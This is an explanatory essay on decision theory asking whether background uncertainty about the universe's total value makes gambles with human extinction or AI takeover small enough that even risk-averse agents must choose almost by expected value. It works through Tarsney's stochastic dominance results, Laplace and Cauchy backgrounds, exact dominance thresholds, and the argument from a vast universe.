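# Are choices about human extinction or AI takeover small gambles compared with the value of the rest of the universe?

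## Gambles with humanity's future and value beyond our reach

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. Human extinction would be one, and so would an AI takeover that permanently left people without control over what happens to them. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers several ways to weigh the risk of such an event against what people might gain by taking that risk. The best known is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, which gives an option's expected value. Many philosophers and economists think an agent may reasonably be more cautious than this. But a few results published around 2020 suggest that such caution makes little practical difference to an agent who cares about the total value of the world and is very unsure how much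 value lies beyond its reach, as long as the gamble is small compared with that uncertainty. It is far from obvious that a gamble with a civilization's entire future can be that small.

### A safe half or a risky whole

Suppose a civilization can choose between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option guarantees a future half as valuable as the best one it could have, perhaps because people permanently give up a powerful technology and much of what they could have built with it. The risky option leads to the best future with probability p and otherwise to extinction.

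Suppose the best future has value a and extinction has value zero. The safe course is then worth a/2 for certain. The risky course leads to the best future with probability p and otherwise to extinction, so its expected value is p × a. An agent who maximizes expected value takes the gamble whenever p is above 0.5. At p = 0.6, this agent accepts a 40% chance of extinction, because 0.6a is more than 0.5a.

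Such an agent is risk-neutral, meaning it ranks gambles by expected value alone. It would choose a 50% chance of saving ten lives over saving one for certain, because the gamble saves five lives in expectation.

A risk-averse agent may refuse the same gambles. The usual way to model risk aversion is with a concave value function, which gives each additional unit of value less weight than the one before. The square root function, for example, gives 100 lives saved a weight of 10 and 300 lives a weight of about 17.3. An agent who maximizes expected weight will save 100 lives for certain rather than take an even chance of saving 300, because the gamble has an expected weight of only about 8.7. A risk-neutral agent will take the gamble, because it saves 150 lives in expectation rather than 100.

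Suppose the second agent applies the square root to the civilization's choice as though nothing else of value existed. The safe course then has about 71% of the weight of the best future, so this agent takes the gamble only if p is above 0.71. With a cube root the threshold is 0.79, and with more sharply curved functions it can be arbitrarily close to 1. At p = 0.6, the two agents therefore disagree about whether to risk extinction, though they agree on every fact and on how good each future would be.

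### Must an agent who values every life equally be risk-neutral?

The cautious agent may appear to be making a mistake, since it seems to count the hundredth life for less than the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* asks whether saving a third person counts for less because you have already saved two others. If it doesn't, giving less weight to each additional life is harder to justify than giving less weight to each additional dollar, because an extra dollar does matter less to someone who is already rich.

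But the cautious agent can reply that a concave function needn't imply that later lives are worth less, since it can instead express an attitude to risk. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2020), in *Exceeding Expectations*, imagines someone who cares only about saving lives, always prefers to save more, and is indifferent between saving any two lives. Even these preferences don't determine how that person should compare risky options.

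Expected utility theory, the standard theory, does not settle the question either. It rests on theorems, the best known by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which show that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, the agent can be described as maximizing the expectation of some numerical function, called its utility. The theorems do not require utility to rise in proportion to lives saved. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, even a total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by total welfare, could use any increasing function of total welfare as the utility function. Tarsney finds this freedom excessive in ordinary cases, where the conditions even allow someone to prefer a 1% chance of saving 1,001 lives to saving 1,000 for certain.

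Others have defended risk neutrality by appeal to the long run. Over a long enough series of independent gambles, the law of large numbers makes it nearly certain that someone who maximizes expected value will do better than someone who follows another rule. According to Tarsney, most decision theorists reject this argument, partly because nobody faces an endless series. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, agrees that the familiar arguments give expected value no advantage over risk-averse rivals, but offers a new one. Zhao argues that when people consider each choice as part of a larger series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to consistently maximize expected value. This reasoning fits the civilization's choice badly, because extinction would leave no later gambles in which the civilization's luck could even out.

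### Stochastic dominance

Nearly everyone accepts a much weaker principle, that we shouldn't choose an option if another stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a probability of reaching each level of total value, and a higher probability for at least one level. To adapt Tarsney's example of coin-toss tickets, suppose one rescue plan saves one person if a coin lands heads and nobody if it lands tails, while another saves two people on tails and nobody on heads. Both plans have a 50% chance of saving at least one person, but only the tails plan can save two. The tails plan therefore dominates the heads plan, even though the heads plan does better if the coin lands heads.

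Choosing a dominated option seems hard to defend, because the other option makes the agent at least as likely to reach any given level of success. This is why the principle holds even in theories that reject much else in expected utility theory. One example is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which lets agents give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble.

Dominance alone does not decide the civilization's choice, because neither option dominates the other. The safe course is certain to reach at least a/2, while the gamble does so only with probability p, but only the gamble can reach a. A cautious agent and a bold one can therefore both respect the dominance principle and choose differently.

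### What uncertainty about the rest of the world does

So far we have considered only the value that the choice affects. An agent who cares about the total value of the world must also count the value that the choice doesn't affect, and three quantities then matter.

Background value is the value in the world that a choice does not affect. For a donor deciding which of two villages should receive medicine, it includes the welfare of everyone who lived a thousand years ago and of any beings on distant planets. The stake is the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes a choice can lead to, leaving background value aside. An operation that will either save two people or kill one has a stake of three lives. In the civilization's choice, the stake is a, the difference in value between the best future and extinction.

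The spread is how widely an agent's probabilities for background value are dispersed. A convenient measure is the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If an agent thinks there is a 25% chance that background value is below −1,000 lives, and a 25% chance that it is above 1,000, the spread is 2,000 lives. (One life here means the value of saving one typical happy human life, and the total can be negative because the world may contain more suffering than happiness.)

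Tarsney argues that background value can matter to a choice even though it is the same whichever option the agent picks. Tarsney's best example concerns Methuselah, the only sentient being there will ever be. Methuselah must choose between a guaranteed 100 years of happy life and a gamble with a 10% chance of 1,500 happy years and a 90% chance of nothing. The gamble has the higher expected value, 150 years against 100, but if these years are all the value there is, either choice looks reasonable.

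Tarsney then introduces a box that, after Methuselah chooses, adds a random number of years to the result. The years are happy if the number is positive and unhappy if it is negative. The number comes from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero here and falls off exponentially on both sides. Tarsney sets its scale at 10,000 years, so the middle half of the distribution spans about 13,900 years, about nine times the 1,500 years at stake in the choice.

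With the box in place, the gamble dominates, meaning that it gives Methuselah a better chance of reaching every level of total value. If Methuselah plays safe, ending up with at least 100 happy years requires the box to give zero or more, which has a probability of exactly 50%. If Methuselah gambles, the probability is about 50.2%. A pessimist might care more about avoiding 5,000 unhappy years, and there the gamble is also slightly ahead, at about 70.1% against 70.0%. Without the box, Methuselah had a good reason to play safe, because doing so guaranteed 100 happy years. The box removes that guarantee, so even extreme caution is no longer a reason to play safe.

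The margins are thin, but dominance requires only that they never reverse. The operation that saves two people or kills one, with even odds, shows why they don't. Compared with doing nothing, it makes the world reach a given target for total value if it succeeds and background value falls short of the target by two lives or less. It makes the world miss the target if it fails and background value would have cleared the target by less than one life. When the agent's probabilities are spread so widely that neighbouring amounts of background value are almost equally likely, a shortfall of up to two lives is nearly twice as likely as a surplus of up to one. The operation therefore raises the chance of reaching the target, wherever the target is.

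The civilization's choice has the same structure. Compared with the safe course, the gamble adds a/2 to the world if it succeeds and takes a/2 away if it fails. If background probabilities barely change over distances as large as a, the total is about as likely to fall just short of a target as to just clear it. The choice then depends on whether success is more likely than failure. The gamble dominates once p is slightly above 0.5, so even a very risk-averse agent has to choose almost as a risk-neutral one would.

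That conclusion depends on how widely the box's outcomes are spread. If Methuselah's box had a scale of 10 years instead of 10,000, the safe option would give a 99.7% chance of at least 50 happy years, and the gamble about 10%. The gamble would then no longer dominate the safe option, and Methuselah might be as cautious as before.

### Where the results came from

By both sides' accounts, Tarsney and a group of economists noticed this effect independently. In *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2020) considered the risks people already face when they make financial decisions, such as uncertain wages and house prices. They proved that whenever one gamble has a higher average payoff than another, there is some independent risk that, when added to both, makes the first dominate the second. Tarsney knew of no earlier discussion of the effect, despite the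 very large literature on stochastic dominance.

Economists already knew that an expected-utility maximizer with a smooth utility function is almost risk-neutral about very small gambles. Pomatto and colleagues point out that their result covers many more kinds of agent, because it assumes only that the agent respects dominance. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) uses this point to challenge the theories economists use to explain everyday caution. It shows that, under plausible levels of background risk, no theory of choice can allow people to respect dominance, take their background risk into account, and still be averse to small gambles.

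We can call results like these near-expected-value results, because background uncertainty makes cautious or permissive rules agree closely with expected value. Pomatto and colleagues proved that for every pair of gambles with different averages, some background risk is large enough to produce this agreement, but not that a single background risk is large enough for every pair. An agent has only the uncertainty that its evidence supports, which may not be enough for a given pair. Whether it is enough also depends on the shape of that uncertainty far from its centre.

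### Why existential choices are the doubtful case

An ordinary charitable choice easily meets the condition. Tarsney puts the spread of our uncertainty about the total value in the universe at a minimum of about a billion lives, and possibly far more. Ten lives, for a donor who could save that many, are one hundred-millionth of even that minimum. Unless the probabilities are tiny, a donor who cares about total value has little room to depart from expected value.

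The stakes are much larger when a civilization's future is at risk. Tarsney cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that civilization descended from Earth might support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. That stake is too large for a spread of a billion (10^9) by 43 orders of magnitude, so the civilization would be in Methuselah's position with the small box, free to refuse the gamble. But Tarsney chose a billion as a safe lower bound, which was enough for ordinary choices. The true spread could be far larger if the universe beyond our reach might hold a great many civilizations or none. Whether the gamble is small therefore depends on how the stake compares with the true spread, and both are enormous and poorly known.

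Existential choices also leave less in the background. Tarsney lists the outcomes of other people's later choices as one source of background uncertainty. These outcomes count as background for the donor, since saving ten people in a village hardly alters them. But extinction would prevent them all, so in the civilization's choice they are part of what is at stake. The remaining background is the past of life on Earth and whatever exists in places that nothing from Earth will ever affect.

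## What "small" means: the stake against the spread

To compare a civilization's stake with the spread of its background uncertainty, we need to know how large the spread must be for a given stake. We can calculate this exactly for some distributions and give a useful general bound for many others.

### Tarsney's model

In Tarsney's model, total value is background value plus the value the chosen option produces. A probability density describes the agent's uncertainty about the background value and is higher around the amounts the agent finds more likely.

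The model rests on two assumptions. The first is that value adds up, so that saving two more people improves the world by the same amount whatever else the world contains. Tarsney points out that for this to hold, the agent's ranking of worlds only has to meet certain conditions, and value doesn't have to come in natural units. The most important condition is that the agent can rank two worlds with the same background by looking only at what the choice produced in each.

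The second assumption is independence. Neither the agent's choice nor the way it turns out carries any information about background value.

Given these assumptions, each possible outcome of an option shifts the background density sideways by its value. The density for total value is the average of the shifted copies, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. The operation that saves two people or kills one, which Tarsney calls the Basic Gamble, moves half the density two lives to the right and the other half one life to the left.

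### The Sufficiency Theorem

For any target, the Basic Gamble can help reach it if the background value falls within a range two lives wide, and can cause a miss if it falls within an adjacent range one life wide. Together these ranges span three lives, which is the gamble's stake. The gamble therefore dominates doing nothing if the background density never changes by more than a factor of two over that distance.

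The factor of two is the operation's expected gain (half of two lives) divided by its expected loss (half of one life). Tarsney's Sufficiency Theorem extends this reasoning to any two options with finitely many outcomes.

Take each level of value x in turn, and subtract the second option's probability of producing at least x from the first option's probability of doing so. Summing the positive differences over all levels (strictly, integrating them) gives the first option's expected upside. Summing the sizes of the negative differences gives its expected downside. Upside minus downside equals the difference in expected value between the options. The theorem states that the first option dominates the second if

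upside ÷ downside > r,

where r is the largest ratio between the background densities at any two points no farther apart than the stake.

The proof uses the fact that an option's effect on the chance of reaching a target is a weighted sum of the differences just described, with background densities as the weights. Within any stretch as long as the stake, the largest weight is at most r times the smallest. In the worst case, the whole upside gets the smallest weight and the whole downside gets the largest, but the upside still outweighs the downside if it is more than r times as large. This holds for every target because r is the largest such ratio anywhere in the distribution.

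In the civilization's choice, the safe course's probability of reaching any level up to a/2 is higher than the gamble's by 1 − p. For levels between a/2 and a, the gamble's probability is higher by p. The gamble's upside is therefore p × a/2 and its downside is (1 − p) × a/2. The ratio of upside to downside is p/(1 − p), the odds of success, and the gamble dominates if these odds are greater than r.

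### Large tails and the tenfold benchmark

r is finite only if there is a limit on how steeply the background density can fall. Tarsney calls a distribution's tails large if the density's proportional rate of change never exceeds some fixed number. For a Laplace distribution with scale ρ, this rate is 1/ρ on both sides of the centre, so the density changes by a factor of at most e^(a/ρ) over a distance a. Laplace tails are as thin as large tails can be. The Cauchy distribution has much heavier tails, because far from its centre its density falls only as the inverse square of the distance.

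Doubling a distribution's width halves the rate at which its density changes. As the distribution widens further, r approaches 1. So if the tails are large, any advantage in expected value, however slight, becomes dominance once the spread is wide enough.

Tarsney gives a benchmark for how much spread is enough. If the interquartile range is ten times the stake, r is about 1.15 for a Laplace background and about 1.22 for a Cauchy background. In the civilization's choice, the theorem then guarantees dominance once p exceeds about 0.535 for the Laplace background or about 0.55 for the Cauchy.

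The benchmark applies to distributions with familiar, smooth shapes. The theorem depends on the steepest part of the density, and a distribution with a wide interquartile range can still have a density that changes abruptly.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an option often becomes dominant before meeting it. Tarsney considers a variant of the operation that kills one person with probability 0.5, saves two with probability p, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is positive if p is above 0.25. With a Laplace background whose middle 95% runs from −500 to 500 lives, the operation dominates doing nothing once p is above about 0.25226. Caution could therefore justify refusing an operation with positive expected value only when p is between 0.25 and about 0.25226, even though Tarsney considers this background implausibly narrow for anyone who cares about the total value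 of the world.

A Cauchy background with the same 95% interval raises the threshold slightly, to about 0.25969, so dominance is harder to achieve despite the heavier tails. This is because a Cauchy distribution has to be much narrower in the middle to match the Laplace's 95% interval. Its interquartile range is about 79 lives, against about 231 for the Laplace, and its density is steeper there.

### An exact threshold for a sure thing against a gamble

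*Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* gives a sharper test. It measures a background by its "exponential size", which is the reciprocal of the fastest proportional rate at which the density rises as value increases. For a Laplace distribution, this is simply ρ. It measures a gamble X by an index of riskiness from the economists Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano, which is the positive number R that solves

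E[e^(−X/R)] = 1,

where E stands for the expected value of what is in the brackets. Accepting a gamble with a positive average dominates declining it if R is no greater than the exponential size of the background. With a Laplace background, the gamble dominates only if this condition holds, so the test is exact.

We can use this test to find how likely success must be before a gamble dominates a sure thing. The derivation is an illustration and does not appear in either paper. Suppose the sure option is worth s, while the gamble yields a with probability p and nothing otherwise. Compared with the sure option, the gamble gains a − s if it succeeds and loses s if it fails. With a Laplace background of scale ρ, it dominates if

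p × e^(−(a − s)/ρ) + (1 − p) × e^(s/ρ) ≤ 1.

Multiplying both sides by e^(−s/ρ) and solving for p gives the threshold

p* = (1 − e^(−s/ρ)) / (1 − e^(−a/ρ)).

If ρ is very large compared with a, p* is almost exactly s/a, the threshold for an agent who maximizes expected value. As ρ shrinks towards zero, p* rises towards 1, and dominance no longer rules out even extreme caution.

In Methuselah's choice between 100 certain years and a 10% chance of 1,500, expected value favours the gamble because its chance of success is above 6.7%. With the box's scale at 10,000 years, the formula gives a dominance threshold of 7.1%, well below 10%, so the gamble also dominates. It would still dominate if the box's scale were only about 1,600 years.

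In the civilization's choice, s is a/2, and the formula simplifies to p* = 1/(1 + e^(−a/(2ρ))). The table gives results for several Laplace backgrounds.

| a/ρ | Spread (IQR) as a multiple of the stake | r | p above which the Sufficiency Theorem guarantees dominance | Exact threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 139 | 1.01 | 0.502 | 0.501 |
| 0.1 | 13.9 | 1.11 | 0.525 | 0.512 |
| 0.139 | 10 | 1.15 | 0.535 | 0.517 |
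| 1 | 1.39 | 2.72 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.139 | about 22,000 | 0.99995 | 0.993 |

By the same reasoning, if p is below 1 − p*, the safe course dominates the gamble, and even an agent who loves risk has to play safe. Dominance leaves the choice open only when p is between 1 − p* and p*. When a/ρ is 0.1, that range runs from 0.488 to 0.512. When a/ρ is 10, it runs from 0.007 to 0.993, which covers almost every gamble worth considering.

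Smallness is therefore a matter of degree, with no sharp change when the spread equals the stake. At that point p* is exactly two thirds, so a cautious civilization may refuse a 60% chance of success but not a 70% chance. As the spread grows, the room for caution shrinks steadily.

The formula also gives the spread needed for a given gamble to dominate the safe course. For the civilization's choice, this is the stake multiplied by ln 2 / ln(p/(1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. At p = 0.6, the spread must be about 1.7 times the stake. The agent who applied a square root to the civilization's future alone demanded a success probability of about 0.71. Once the spread is more than about 0.8 times the stake, that agent would turn down some gambles that dominate the safe course.

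### Why a more cautious value function doesn't help

The following calculation, also an illustration, shows why an agent cannot avoid these limits by adopting a more sharply curved value function.

Let u be any increasing function that the agent uses to weigh total value, and let B be the unknown background. If a choice adds x to the world, the agent gives it an expected weight of

U(x) = E[u(B + x)].

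The agent's attitude to the gamble depends on the shape of U, which averages u over all the places where the background might put the world. Suppose this average is finite and the background density β never changes at a proportional rate faster than 1/ρ. For a smooth u (and under mild conditions that allow differentiation inside the average), the first and second derivatives of U are

U′(x) = ∫ u′(y) β(y − x) dy

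U″(x) = −∫ u′(y) β′(y − x) dy.

In the second integral, the size of β′ is at most β/ρ, and u′ is never negative because u is increasing. The second integral can therefore be no larger in size than the first divided by ρ:

|U″(x)| ≤ U′(x)/ρ.

This inequality limits how quickly U′, the marginal value of adding to the world, can change. Over the whole stake, U′ can change by a factor of at most e^(a/ρ). If a/ρ is 0.1, the last unit of value the choice could add counts for at least about 90% as much as the first, however sharply u curves.

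Suppose an agent gives value below zero ten times the weight of value above zero. If nothing else existed, this agent would be extremely cautious about gambles that might take the world below zero. Now suppose there is a Laplace background centred at zero, with a scale ten times the stake. The agent no longer knows which side of zero the world is on, and a choice that adds value is almost as likely to add it on one side as on the other. The marginal value of the first unit is 5.5, the average of 1 and 10. Once the choice has added the full stake, marginal value is about 5.07, a drop of only 8%. Even if the agent gave value below zero a million times the weight, the drop would stay under 10%.

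The bound on U also implies that no agent whose expected weights are finite can demand a probability higher than p* before taking the gamble. Marginal value can fall no faster than e^(−x/ρ), and an agent for whom it falls exactly that fast takes the gamble only above p*. An agent who cares only about keeping total value above some very low target behaves this way when the background is Laplace.

The requirement that expected weights be finite rules out some very cautious agents. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion has the same attitude to a gamble however much value the world already contains. Its value function is −e^(−cx), where a larger c means more caution. Averaging this function over a background only multiplies it by a constant, so U has the same shape as u and the agent is as cautious as before. If c is below 1/ρ, the agent was already within the bound. If c is 1/ρ or more,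 every option has an expected weight of minus infinity under a Laplace background, so expected utility cannot rank the options.

*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* acknowledges that thick tails exclude this family of functions, so it considers only functions that are bounded or grow no faster than some polynomial. This restriction may exclude the very agents who would resist the conclusion, but the dominance argument still applies to them because it never averages u. It compares only the probabilities of reaching each level of total value, which exist even when expected weights do not. An extremely cautious agent could still reject the gamble, but would then be rejecting an option that is more likely to reach every level.

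### Small stakes, small probabilities and small advantages

A gamble can have a small chance of success and still have a large stake, because the stake doesn't depend on how likely the outcomes are. Suppose an agent can either save one person for certain or take a one in 1,000 chance of saving 2,000, which saves two people in expectation. If the background has a Laplace distribution with a scale of 167 lives, the threshold p* is about 0.006, six times the actual chance of success, so the agent may refuse the gamble. If only the scale changes, to 200,000 lives, p* falls to 0.0005025, barely above the 0.0005 at which the expected values are equal, and the agent must accept. However, Tarsney's Necessity Theorem shows that below some probability, no prize is large enough to produce dominance.

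A small difference in expected value doesn't make a gamble small either, because a narrower advantage requires a wider background spread. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* gives the example of a coin toss that wins $11 or loses $10. Its expected gain is 50 cents, and its riskiness is about 110. A Laplace background therefore needs a standard deviation of at least $156, or an interquartile range of about seven times the $21 stake. The Basic Gamble has a much larger advantage relative to its stake, so the same test requires an interquartile range slightly smaller than the stake.

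The paper also proves that if no gain or loss is larger than M and the expected gain is ε, the riskiness of the gamble is at most M²/ε. Halving every amount in a gamble also halves the spread it needs, but halving only the expected gain doubles the upper limit on riskiness.

Low odds and near ties can therefore leave a lot of room for caution when the stake is astronomical. If the civilization's gamble succeeds with a probability of 0.51, the spread must be at least 17 times the stake for the gamble to dominate. At 0.501, it must be at least 173 times the stake. If the best future holds 10^52 lives, a one-point advantage is worth 10^50 lives in expectation, yet two agents who both respect dominance could disagree about whether to pursue it.

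### When the tails are thinner

A normal distribution does not have large tails. At a distance d from its centre, its density falls at a proportional rate of d/σ², where σ is the standard deviation. This rate grows without limit as d increases, so r is infinite for every stake. Widening the distribution only increases the distance at which the density reaches any given rate of fall.

Suppose the background for the Basic Gamble is normal, with a standard deviation of 1,000 lives. For targets near the centre, the operation improves the chance of success, just as it does with a Laplace background. But for targets more than about 480,000 lives below the centre, the density is so steep that the operation makes success less likely, so it doesn't dominate doing nothing. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* shows that no normal background can turn every advantage in expected value into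 dominance. Neither can a background with a fixed minimum, because the safe course would then guarantee a level of total value that the gamble could miss, as it did for Methuselah without the box.

In the example, the failure occurs 480 standard deviations from the centre, at levels with a probability below one in 10^50,000. Most people would be happy to ignore levels that improbable. Near the centre, a normal distribution behaves much like a large-tailed one, so an agent who ignores levels more than six standard deviations below the centre can treat it roughly as a Laplace distribution with a scale of σ/6. But an agent with constant absolute risk aversion would not ignore those levels. Its expected weights are finite under a normal background, so it can be as cautious as it likes and still respect dominance and rank its options.

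A floor on losses solves the problem for money. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* considers a person whose wealth is normally distributed around $100,000 but cannot fall below zero because of limited liability. Accepting the coin toss to win $11 or lose $10 then dominates refusing it if the standard deviation is at least $3,319, about 21 times what a Laplace background requires. The total value of the world has no comparable floor, since suffering could in principle outweigh happiness by any amount. The result for total value therefore requires large tails, which Tarsney argues our actual uncertainty has.

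### When the background is not independent

Independence can fail even if the choice has no influence on the rest of the universe. Suppose the civilization's gamble depends on surviving a dangerous technology, and nobody knows how hard such technologies are to survive. If they are easy to survive, the gamble is more likely to succeed and civilizations elsewhere are more likely to have flourished. Success therefore tends to come in worlds that already contain a lot of value.

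Suppose the background still has a Laplace shape and a/ρ is 0.1, so that p* would be 0.512 under independence. Suppose also that the centre of the background is lower by ρ, ten times the stake, in worlds where the gamble would fail. For low targets, the worlds in which the gamble takes value away then matter e (about 2.7) times as much, relative to the worlds in which it adds value, as they would under independence. The odds of success must be higher by the same factor, so this dependence raises the threshold from 0.512 to about 0.74.

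The opposite correlation also weakens the result. If the background value is higher by ρ in worlds where the gamble would fail, a pessimist has more reason to take the gamble, because the losses fall in worlds that are otherwise better. But an agent who cares mainly about reaching very high totals has a reason to refuse, because the gamble removes value from worlds that might have reached them. The threshold for dominance is then about 0.72.

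In both cases, the gamble has the higher expected value whenever p is above 0.5, because the background adds the same amount on average to either option. The stake is also small by the tenfold benchmark, but dominance requires far better odds than would be expected from that benchmark, because the agent's uncertainty about the background is partly uncertainty about whether its own gamble would succeed.

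## Why a vast universe is not the same as an uncertain one

In the results so far, a stake is small because the agent is very unsure about the background. A simpler argument appeals only to how much value the background contains. If the universe is already full of value, humanity's whole future adds only a tiny amount, and even a cautious agent's value function is almost straight over a change that small. *No Easy Eutopia*, an August 2025 Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, gives the most direct published version. If the argument works, we can call existential choices small without measuring the agent's uncertainty about the background.

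### The argument from size

The essay is about how many of humanity's possible futures would be nearly as good as the best one. It measures a future's value on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. Any other future has value p if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and probability 1 − p of extinction.

This measure already includes an attitude to risk. If value is linear in resources, a guaranteed half of the resources, equally well used, is as good as an even chance of all or nothing. The civilization faces this choice when p is 0.5.

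Linear views have consequences that many people resist. The essay describes a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and very happy lives within our solar system. The part of the universe we could affect has about 10^22 stars. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is therefore better than the certainty of this utopia. If value is proportional to the number of stars used, the gamble is better by a factor of about 10^17. An obvious way to avoid this is to put an upper bound on value, so that extra galaxies eventually add very little.

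Forethought's essay replies that a bound makes no practical difference if it applies to the universe as a whole:

1. The value of the world is a bounded and strictly concave function of everything good and bad in it.
2. The universe is vast. On leading cosmological theories, the part we can observe is tiny compared with the whole, which may even be infinite.
3. A universe that large very likely contains a vast number of other civilizations, including beings who matter morally.
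4. The difference that a civilization from Earth could make to the value of the universe is therefore tiny.
5. Strictly concave functions are approximately linear over small changes.
6. For practical purposes, value is therefore linear in the resources humanity controls.

In a figure caption in *Better Futures*, the series that contains the essay, MacAskill (2025) adds that the function must be differentiable, which rules out kinks, and that the difference humans could make is "proportionally tiny".

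The conclusion is about which prospects are better, and the essay allows that it might still be wrong to take large risks on other people's behalf. It separately discusses views that bound only the value of the difference humanity makes. Step 2 allows for an infinite universe, but the rest of the argument works only if the total value is finite, because adding a future of finite value to an infinite amount leaves the total unchanged.

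### Small compared with what?

Step 5 is true at any fixed point, because a short enough stretch of a smooth function looks straight however sharply the function curves. But the argument fixes the length of the stretch at humanity's stake, a, and moves the starting point up to a total that depends on the background. How short a stretch must be to look straight may be different there.

To see what step 5 requires, suppose the agent knows that the background value is exactly b, and let u be its value function. For small x,

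u(b + x) ≈ u(b) + u′(b)x + ½u″(b)x².

The function is nearly linear over the stake if the last term is much smaller than the one before it. This means a must be small compared with u′/|u″|, roughly the distance over which the slope of u changes appreciably. We can judge this by comparing a with b only if that distance grows as b does.

With a logarithmic function, it does grow, because the distance is simply b. As an illustration, we can calculate what an even chance of adding a or nothing is worth to such an agent. The equivalent sure amount c satisfies

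ln(b + c) = ½ ln b + ½ ln(b + a),

so c = √(b(b + a)) − b. If b is 1,000 times a, the gamble is worth 0.4999a for certain. A risk-neutral agent would value it at 0.5a, so here the argument from size works very well.

The essay, however, is concerned with functions that have an upper bound, and the logarithm has none. One bounded function is v/(v + K), where v is the total value of the world (assumed positive) and K is a constant. It rises towards 1 as v grows, and equals 1/2 when v equals K. Its slope also changes more slowly as v grows. If b is 1000a and K equals a, the even chance is worth 0.4998a.

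Now take another bounded function,

u(v) = 1 − e^(−v/K).

It too rises towards 1. But with a background of b, an option that adds x gets the score 1 − e^(−b/K) × e^(−x/K). The background multiplies every option's shortfall from the upper bound by the same factor, so it cancels when the agent compares options. The even chance is worth

c = −K ln(½ + ½e^(−a/K)),

and b doesn't appear in this formula at all. If K equals a, the gamble is worth 0.38a however large the universe is.

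| Value function | b = a | b = 10a | b = 1000a |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln v | 0.414a | 0.488a | 0.4999a |
| v/(v + K), with K = a | 0.400a | 0.478a | 0.4998a |
| 1 − e^(−v/K), with K = a | 0.380a | 0.380a | 0.380a |
| 1 − e^(−v/K), with K = 10a | 0.488a | 0.488a | 0.488a |

In the civilization's choice, the exponential agent with K equal to a takes the gamble only if the chance of success is above 62%. If K is a tenth of a, the chance must be above 99.3%. Both thresholds would be the same if nothing existed beyond Earth.

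This agent has not overlooked how small humanity's stake is. If b is 1000a, humanity's best future is a thousandth of the background, and the whole stake changes u by less than 10^−434, so Step 4 is true whether we measure the difference in goods or in units of u. But the agent only compares differences in u with one another, and as Forethought's essay notes, such a function can be rescaled freely without changing any ranking. After rescaling, the first half of the stake still counts for about 1.65 times as much as the second half.

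So the argument from size needs a further premise, that the function's curvature fades as the total grows. An upper bound doesn't guarantee this, because the curvature depends on how the function approaches the bound. If the distance to the bound shrinks like a power of v, the curvature fades, but if it shrinks exponentially, the curvature stays the same. If it shrinks faster than exponentially, an agent can be more cautious in a larger universe. With 1 − e^(−(v/100a)²), for example, the even chance is worth 0.475a when b is 1000a but only 0.283a when b is 10,000a.

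### What uncertainty does instead

A known background value, however large, can't make one option dominate another that it didn't already dominate. If the agent knows that the universe contains value b, the safe course guarantees at least b + a/2, just as Methuselah's safe option guaranteed 100 years without the box.

However, the total value of the universe can be uncertain without being large. Tarsney notes that shifting the whole background distribution up or down doesn't change which options dominate others, since it shifts the totals for all options equally. Methuselah's box was centred on zero, so it was as likely to take happy years away as to add them, and it still made the gamble dominate.

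Uncertainty also changes the exponential case. Suppose the background B has a Laplace distribution with centre m and scale ρ. The expected score of an option that adds x for certain is

1 − e^(−x/K) × E[e^(−B/K)].

Far below the centre, the probability density shrinks by a factor of e over every distance ρ, while e^(−B/K) grows by a factor of e over every distance K. If K is greater than ρ, the density shrinks faster than the other factor grows, and the expectation is finite:

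E[e^(−B/K)] = e^(−m/K) / (1 − ρ²/K²).

If K is 2ρ, the uncertainty multiplies every option's expected shortfall by 4/3. Because this factor is the same for every option, it cancels out, just as b did. The multiplier grows without limit as K falls towards ρ. Once the scale ρ is at least K, the expectation is no longer finite and the function cannot rank the options, as we saw for agents with constant absolute risk aversion. Such an agent needs another way to choose, and if ρ is much larger than the stake, any rule that respects dominance allows it little caution.

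Risk-neutral agents can face a similar problem. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence plausibly supports a distribution over the future's value that, like a Cauchy distribution, has no defined expectation. Risk neutrality based on expected value alone would then imply that no real-world option is ever better than any other. So the breakdown of the exponential function is no special reason to trust expected value over it. We can still use dominance to compare the options in such cases.

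The uncertainty must also extend to negative values. If the background could be enormous but never below zero, e^(−B/K) would never exceed 1, its expectation would always be finite, and the exponential agent would keep all its caution however wide the spread. Being unsure whether there are a thousand flourishing civilizations or a trillion would make no difference. To lose that caution, the agent must give some probability to worlds where bad things outweigh good ones by arbitrarily large amounts, and those probabilities must not fall off too fast. Tarsney considers it unassailable that we should give some probability to average welfare being negative. Combined with deep uncertainty about how many beings there are, this produces the lower tail that the result needs.

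### Bounds on both sides

An agent can avoid infinite expectations by using a function that is bounded below as well as above. Suppose u is 1 − e^(−v/K) when the total v is positive and e^(v/K) − 1 when it is negative. The function then flattens out in both directions, and its expectation is finite for any background.

Let K equal a again. If the agent knows the background is 1000a, a 50% chance of adding a, and otherwise nothing, is worth 0.38a, as before. If it knows the background is −1000a, the same chance is worth 0.62a, because this function favours risk when the total is negative. The agent would therefore accept the civilization's gamble at a 38% chance of success in the bad universe but require 62% in the good one.

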